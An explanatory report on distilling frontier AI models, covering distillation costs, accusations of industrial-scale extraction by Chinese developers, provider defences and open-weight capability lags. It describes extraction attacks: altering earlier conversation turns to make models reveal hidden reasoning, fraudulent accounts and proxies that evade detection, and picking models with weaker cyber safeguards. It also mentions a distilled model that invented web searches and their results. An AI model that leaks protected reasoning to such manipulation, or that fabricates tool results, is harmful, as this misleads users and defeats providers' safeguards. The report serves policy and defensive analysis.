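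A student model trained on reasoning can split a problem into steps and use each result in the next, while one trained only on final answers has to produce the result immediately, with only the computation that goes into a few tokens. Training can also correct the student at each step of the reasoning, whereas an answer of "42" doesn't show how to reach it.

Answers in the wrong format may partly explain the near-zero starting score, but the student trained on answers without reasoning had seen the right format and still failed almost every problem. Training on the reasoning may also have brought out ability the student already had. That would fit the much smaller gain Allouah and colleagues found on MATH, a harder set of problems.

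The Shanghai project's student model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B, solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview. A difference of one problem could easily be luck, and the comparison leaves out the student's score before distillation. *Scaling of Search and Learning* identifies the teacher as o1-mini, a model in the same family as o1-preview that solved 21 of the problems.

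Huang and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning habits carried over to other subjects. They selected about 5,000 of the o1 answers that contained self-correction and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. They fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Three experts scored the model's answers to 100 questions, mostly about long-term planning. After fine-tuning, the average score rose from 81.6 to 88 on half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other half.

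As in 2023, human judges preferred the new answers, but factual accuracy did not improve. On one Chinese test it fell from 69% to 63%, partly because the model had started to invent web searches and their results. The score on one of three safety tests fell from 92% to 86.5%.

DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models shows more clearly how the student's size matters. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME, MATH and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The sizes count only the weights each model uses for a single token, and R1 has many more in total.

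| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it kept less than half of R1's scores on AIME and GPQA. Judged on a single benchmark, distillation can therefore look nearly lossless or quite poor. Epoch AI estimates that such a distillation needs only about 4 billion tokens of data.

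### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple program can score attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer. For an essay or a research plan, a developer can have a strong model grade each attempt against a list of criteria. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as this kind of grader.

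Lambert doubts that such grading adds much, because model graders are unreliable and a long training run would need too many grades from an expensive model such as Claude Fable. A developer could reduce this expense by distilling the grader, which means training a cheaper model on its judgements to get a usable but noisy copy. *Mid-Harness* (2026) distilled a grader for agents that work through a computer's command line, where the grader compares possible next actions. Training on a frontier model's judgements raised the cheaper grader's agreement with that model from 59% to 75% of paired comparisons. It picked the same best action 58% of the time, up from 39%. Agreement was lower in the later stages of long tasks.

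### What a million answers would cost

According to Lambert, developers' sets of worked examples for fine-tuning have contained on the order of a million prompts. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange with a frontier model. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's top model. If nearly all the tokens are output, then:

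- at 10,000 tokens each, a million answers cost 1,000,000 × 10,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $400,000
- at 25,000 tokens each, they cost $1 million

Prompts of 500 tokens would add only $4,000. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charges half price for requests that can wait, which would reduce the range to $200,000 to $500,000. A developer who filters the answers and keeps one in four would pay $1.6 million to $4 million at standard prices for a million good ones.

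Training on the answers is cheap by comparison. It takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass over 25 billion tokens with a student model the size of R1 would take about 5.6 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 0.14% of Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute. This would cost about $10,000 at the chip rents DeepSeek assumed for V3.

At standard prices and without filtering, the answers would cost 7% to 18% of the $5.6 million for V3's final training run, and at most 1% of the $100 million reported for GPT-4. But the developer needs a capable student model to begin with, so it doesn't follow that $1 million buys a model like GPT-4. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) can be misread in the same way. It compares 1.2 million GPU-hours for training an 8-billion-weight model from scratch with about 622 for a distilled one. The lower figure must leave out the compute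 used to train the base model, because so few GPU-hours could not produce such a model from scratch.

That omission matters less when a group can download a strong open-weight base model, because the group then has to pay only for the answers and the fine-tuning.

### What the student still needs

Distilled answers mostly help a student model get started on a new kind of task. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning. A developer therefore still needs chips, well-designed practice tasks, and engineers who can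 keep the training stable.

The Zyphra researcher also notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 using only reinforcement learning on a base model, with no worked examples. That version was less efficient and its output was somewhat odd, but it learned to reason. A developer who lost access to American models could use that method or pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies already do, though experts are slower and more expensive.

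Choosing a teacher is also difficult. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo and OpenThoughts, two open projects that publish their methods, have struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to the strongest available teachers. A smaller model often works better, for reasons that are not well understood. If this holds generally, denying a rival access to the best model may hinder it less than one would expect.

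Huang and colleagues argue that a student model cannot be more capable than its teacher. A White House memorandum in April 2026 also said that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus.

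The ceiling seems real for a student model that only imitates its teacher. A developer can get past it by keeping only the teacher's best answers, combining several teachers or continuing with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning again requires computation.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters collected cannot resolve the disagreement, because they show how widely developers use distillation but not how much it improved their models.

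No published estimate of distillation's effect on the lag is convincing. Ho, at Epoch AI, guesses that distillation cuts the computation needed several-fold but not tenfold, based on a few indirect cases. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. In the R1 case, distillation appeared to cut computation several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH.

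For a developer with a tenth of the leader's money, the cost formula implies that a threefold saving would cut the delay from about 18 months to 10 if a is 3, or from 10 months to 5 if a is 10. The true effect could be well outside that range. To measure it, someone would have to train the same strong base model twice with equal computation, once with a frontier model's answers and once without, and compare the results on a broad set of tests. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment near the frontier.

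Lambert expects distillation to have less effect as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance, and thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late for its answers to have been used to train Kimi K3. Lambert still considers distillation very useful when a developer moves into a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

The evidence is stronger for narrow skills, where both Gudibande and colleagues' experiment and Epoch AI's comparison found the largest gains. Researchers linked to China's military widely use distillation to build small, specialised models that run on local machines, according to another Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline. A limit on large training runs would do little to stop a buyer who wants one such skill once a capable teacher model is available.

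## Whether providers can stop unauthorized distillation

Whether a developer can find a capable model to distill depends partly on the model's provider. American companies object to competitors who violate their terms of use by collecting answers on a huge scale, usually through accounts opened under false names. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers has to get them through a third party.

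### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. It attributed over 16 million exchanges (a request and Claude's answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, combines the two disclosures and gives a total of roughly 49,000 accounts.

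In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) gave larger figures and named seven Chinese developers.

| Company | February and June disclosures | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
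| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Alibaba's two figures overlap, so adding them would double-count. The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training.

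The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

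Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. SCSP notes that Alibaba has denied a separate accusation about GPU supply, which has no bearing on the distillation counts.

### How strong the evidence is

The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls against China, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published plans. Some other American companies saw the same actors on their platforms. The Reuters review of Chinese papers, patents and job notices, which did not depend on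 any provider's logs, also found that the practice was widespread. It seems very likely that large campaigns took place, though their exact size is less certain.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. In most of Zhipu's exchanges, for instance, Claude cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own models.

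The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of those models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, both after that period ended. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out about a month after R1's release in January 2025.

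The agencies probably mean later versions with the same names. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the updated R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably came out too late to have contributed to anything before V3.2. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller variant were available before the original R1, and none of these is a reasoning model. The list is therefore weak evidence that the original R1 learned to reason from an American model.

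The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The complaint is fair, but a million answers from frontier models at current list prices would have added less than a fifth to the total.

The claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also doubtful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of the September report, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. Its case studies describe Zhipu trying Fable and giving up, while the Moonshot traffic they cover went mostly to Opus, a different class of model. Lambert also doubts that Fable 5 came out early enough to be used in this way. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but the public accounts are hard to reconcile.

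Benchmark scores also cannot show how much distillation helped. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted. The gap then widened in a year when, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling, though it might have widened further without distillation. SCSP warns that the scores cannot separate copying from good engineering.

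### Why useful answers are hard to protect

A provider can keep a model's weights and word probabilities secret, but it has to give paying customers the model's output, such as a working program or a worked proof, and that text can also train a student model. The provider cannot take the text back, and anything that makes it less useful for training is likely to make it less informative to the customer too.

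Commercial proxy services, often called transfer stations, resell access to American models in places where the developers do not offer it. According to Anthropic, some also save their users' conversations and sell them to AI developers. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up such a service, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Resold conversations are especially difficult to prevent because the person asking the questions may be an honest user with an ordinary task. The traffic Moonshot forwarded to Claude also consisted of real requests from real customers. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of these requests in ten days and had a network of 5,380 accounts to send them through. If it used every account, the average would be fewer than six requests per account per day.

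### Identity checks and detection

By February 2026 Anthropic had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the programmes that fraudsters exploited most often. It can now also require proof of identity from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. Honest customers lose some privacy, and those without acceptable documents may lose access. The checks do little to stop a distiller who uses a login stolen from a legitimate company, which Anthropic says is common.

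Detection depends on patterns across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. Accounts may also share a payment method or send requests with coordinated timing, as DeepSeek's did. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

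Limiting the number of requests from each account would not be enough to stop unauthorized distillation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, which a busy coding agent might also send. Proxy services mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests and replace accounts as they lose them. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

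Detection also flags some legitimate users. Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its newer detection systems below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but legitimate customers may still be charged for a blocked request. If 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked and errors were independent, a software agent making 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, errors probably affect people whose work resembles distillation more often, such as researchers who ask a model thousands of similar questions.

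### Hiding the reasoning

A student model learns far more from written reasoning than from answers alone, so providers have put much of their effort into concealing that reasoning. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original. Claude can still use the original in later turns of a conversation without the customer seeing it.

Distillers have responded by manipulating the model into restating content that was supposed to stay hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which OpenAI first saw in early July 2026. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database.

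A common distillation trick is to change the earlier part of a conversation so that the model reveals its reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning. OpenAI took a similar step and began scanning the data its models send to outside tools. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents these safeguards as part of a defence that also includes model training, detection and enforcement.

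OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements in their defenses against distillation. On OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted fell 10- to 100-fold.

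These results are encouraging, but a low average success rate can still leave a determined copier with a method that works. One developer tried over 12,000 requests against Claude, each with a different technique, then used the few successful ones in a larger campaign. At a 0.2% success rate, 12,000 techniques would yield 24 that work. The defence depends on how quickly the provider notices and blocks those techniques.

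A 99% reduction may also leave enough data to be useful. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90% to 99% would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million over three months, and developers' fine-tuning sets have contained about a million prompts. Much of the remaining data might be of little use, especially if it lacked the reasoning. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the reduction would look larger than it was if distillers moved to better-hidden channels.

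Researchers disagree about how much a model's hidden reasoning helps those who copy it. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks and found that they learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains further. They also found that data easily available from current APIs can improve reasoning as much as the full hidden text.

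The two findings may be compatible, since OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested particular skills. If so, hiding a model's reasoning hinders a copier with few chips more than one with enough for a long training run after distillation. Chip restrictions and defences against distillation would then be more useful together than either is alone.

The new restrictions hurt honest customers mainly by preventing them from checking how the model reached its answer. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Before an agent does any damage, its written reasoning may show that it has stopped following instructions. The restrictions also inconvenience developers who edit earlier messages for legitimate reasons. OpenAI's system, for example, discards the reasoning that followed the edited message.

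### Altering answers and sharing intelligence

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less valuable. Unlike a ban, this doesn't alert the copier right away that they need a new account. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would unknowingly receive worse answers, which could be dangerous in a medical or engineering task. The agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. To pass those tests, the changes would have to be small or rare, which would also limit the harm to a model trained on the answers.

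The agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud companies and API resellers share intelligence, because a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each. Sharing also matters because distillers can go wherever the defences are weakest. Anthropic reports that Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best model, before releasing GLM 5.3, but gave up when Fable's cybersecurity safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

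Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. With wider sharing, more companies would exchange information about customers, some of whom will be innocent.

### Contracts, trade secrets and sanctions

Providers can close accounts that break their terms of use, but the terms have not deterred the accused companies. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a 2026 memo from a think tank that favours government intervention, argues that those companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial. A provider could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who was behind the false accounts and collect damages from a company in China.

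Trade-secret law offers heavier penalties, but how it applies to distillation is uncertain. US law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. It allows people to learn how a product works by studying it, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation. A provider could argue that using false identities made the copying illegal, and a defendant could reply that it only studied answers the provider was selling. A model's hidden reasoning probably has a stronger claim to protection than its ordinary answers, because providers try to conceal it. IAPS thinks the law might cover a model's capabilities as a whole but acknowledges that this would be a new interpretation.

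That question also affects sanctions. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners whom the government identifies as having knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens US national security or economic stability. The law also covers those who significantly support the theft, which could include proxy services. The government first used it in February 2026, in a different case. IAPS recommends considering it for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

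US officials can add a company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. They don't have to prove that anyone stole a trade secret. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company controlled goods, software or technology, and the government normally refuses. In September 2025, a rule extended these restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one, but the government later suspended the rule until November 2026.

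Putting a company on the US Entity List makes it harder for the company to buy the chips needed to train on stolen answers, but it doesn't stop employees from reaching an API through a proxy. The United States listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and both appear in Anthropic's September report. Sanctions on the proxy services might do more to restrict access, although new services could replace the sanctioned ones.

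The US government issued a White House memorandum on distillation in April 2026 and the joint advisory in September. The advisory recommends defences to American companies but does not itself penalise the companies it accuses. IAPS also wants NIST, the US standards agency, to develop minimum defences for smaller model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, which may lack the expertise to design their own.

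### What an API still protects

Keeping a model behind an API protects its weights and safeguards, so a distiller has to train a separate model. A small terrorist group probably could not do that, but it could download one that another developer had distilled and published.

A model that refuses dangerous questions can still pass on dangerous capabilities through distillation. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the stolen exchanges contain little about either subject. The distilled model acquires the original's general reasoning skill without its safeguards. A provider would therefore have to protect ordinary conversations about programming and mathematics as well as the few that concern pathogens.

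Offering a model only through an API mainly delays rival developers. The provider can make each distillation campaign slower and more expensive, but every new model it sells gives rivals a better one to distill. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model is probably the most reliable defence, but the provider gives up most of its customers, and the protection lasts only until someone sells or publishes another model with the same capabilities.

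## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time from when a closed model reaches a given score to when an open-weight model matches it. Recent estimates range from about two to seven months. They differ partly because researchers test different skills and their data end on different dates.

### How to compute a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days from that model's release to the release of the open model's weights.

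Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released and the lag grows by a day every day until one is.

The measured lag can therefore depend heavily on the date. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have reached about 195 days in early November and then dropped to 64 overnight.

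A lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the closed models' scores are now. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368. If it had scored 400, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind.

### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the measurement in May and found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

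Small errors in the scores can change these figures a lot. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting back to Gemini 3 Pro, as Raschka's method would, gives a lag of five months. If Kimi K2.6's true score were two points lower, which is within Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 148 to 159, the count would go back to GPT-5 and the lag would be over eight months. Edwards and Emberson also compare the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may be towards the low end of what the data support.

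CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. It uses data from METR, a group that times how long skilled people need for each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If closed models double that length every d months, and can handle tasks r times as long as open ones can, then:

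lag = d × log₂(r)

In Mozilla's calculation, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months (d), and closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do (r), which gives a lag of 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model that far behind it would manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla advocates open-source AI and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, but the result is close to Epoch AI's.

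The gap varies widely around the average, depending on the skill. In tests that Mozilla collected, most of them run by vendors, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's best model. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that Claude would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Anyone who wants to restrict a particular capability needs to know the lag for that capability, but researchers have measured few of these lags.

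### Cybersecurity

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in two ways for its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first set of tests has 70 narrow tasks, each needing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest are meant for a technically trained person with little security knowledge, and the hardest for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

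The other tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish without help. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier in hacking.

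The longer lag on the ranges suggests that open-weight models are worse at carrying out a long plan than at solving separate problems. But AISI has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because the model loses track of the whole attack. The ranges also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one doesn't prove a model could break into a well-defended company.

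CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before its weights were released. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

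Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October figure for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. This looks worse for open models than AISI's four to seven months, mostly because the two count the gap differently. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry counts back from October, but Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). At that point GPT-5.4 was about six months old and GPT-5.5 about four. AISI counts between release dates, and on that basis the two estimates roughly agree.

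| Source | What the tests cover | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General capability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months for the better model |
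| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months, counted to October |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Biology

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in months, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biological capabilities, although much of the case for nonproliferation rests on those capabilities. The closest estimate comes from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which found that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

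CAISI's biology test measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The model answered more often than American models did, which is evidence about its safeguards, not its skill. CAISI also ran GPQA, a graduate-level science test that includes biology, on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. But a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

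### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's measurements suggest that the lag has shortened. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months on hacking, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary*, put the general lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) reach the same conclusion with a different method in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They divide the history of language models into three eras, focused first on scaling up, then on reasoning models and then on agents, and test the leading models of each era on benchmarks typical of it. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model fell by about half. Separating the eras makes sense because a test that distinguished models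 well in 2023 no longer does. But three eras provide only two comparisons, and the result depends on which models and tests the researchers chose.

Other series show no decline. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and the two Kimi models were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. The trend also depends on the index. The blog post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the lag using the ECI and finds that the curve differs noticeably from one based on an Artificial Analysis index, in which the lag falls steeply at the end.

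In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. They seem unlikely to do so through copying alone, because a developer that depends on another company's methods and answers has to wait for them.

Cloutier and colleagues better explain the mixed evidence by proposing that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new kind of improvement and jumps ahead, then others work out how and catch up. Open models therefore appear further behind when measured just after a jump than they do a few months later.

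The most recent jump in hacking ability came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. At first they did not. In the joint test, the best closed models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in an average of 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. GLM-5.3, announced a month after Kimi K3, closed much of that gap. In late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM-5.3 strong at building complete exploits on its own. The paper is by employees of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI found something similar. In its test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox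 security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Closed models had improved by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points above the open-weight GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but behind the leading models.

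Open-weight models probably trail closed ones by less than they did in 2024, but there is little sign that the lag has shrunk steadily since 2025. A planner could reasonably assume that an open-weight model will match a new closed one after three to seven months, and take longer to match it on some skills.

### What can bias a lag

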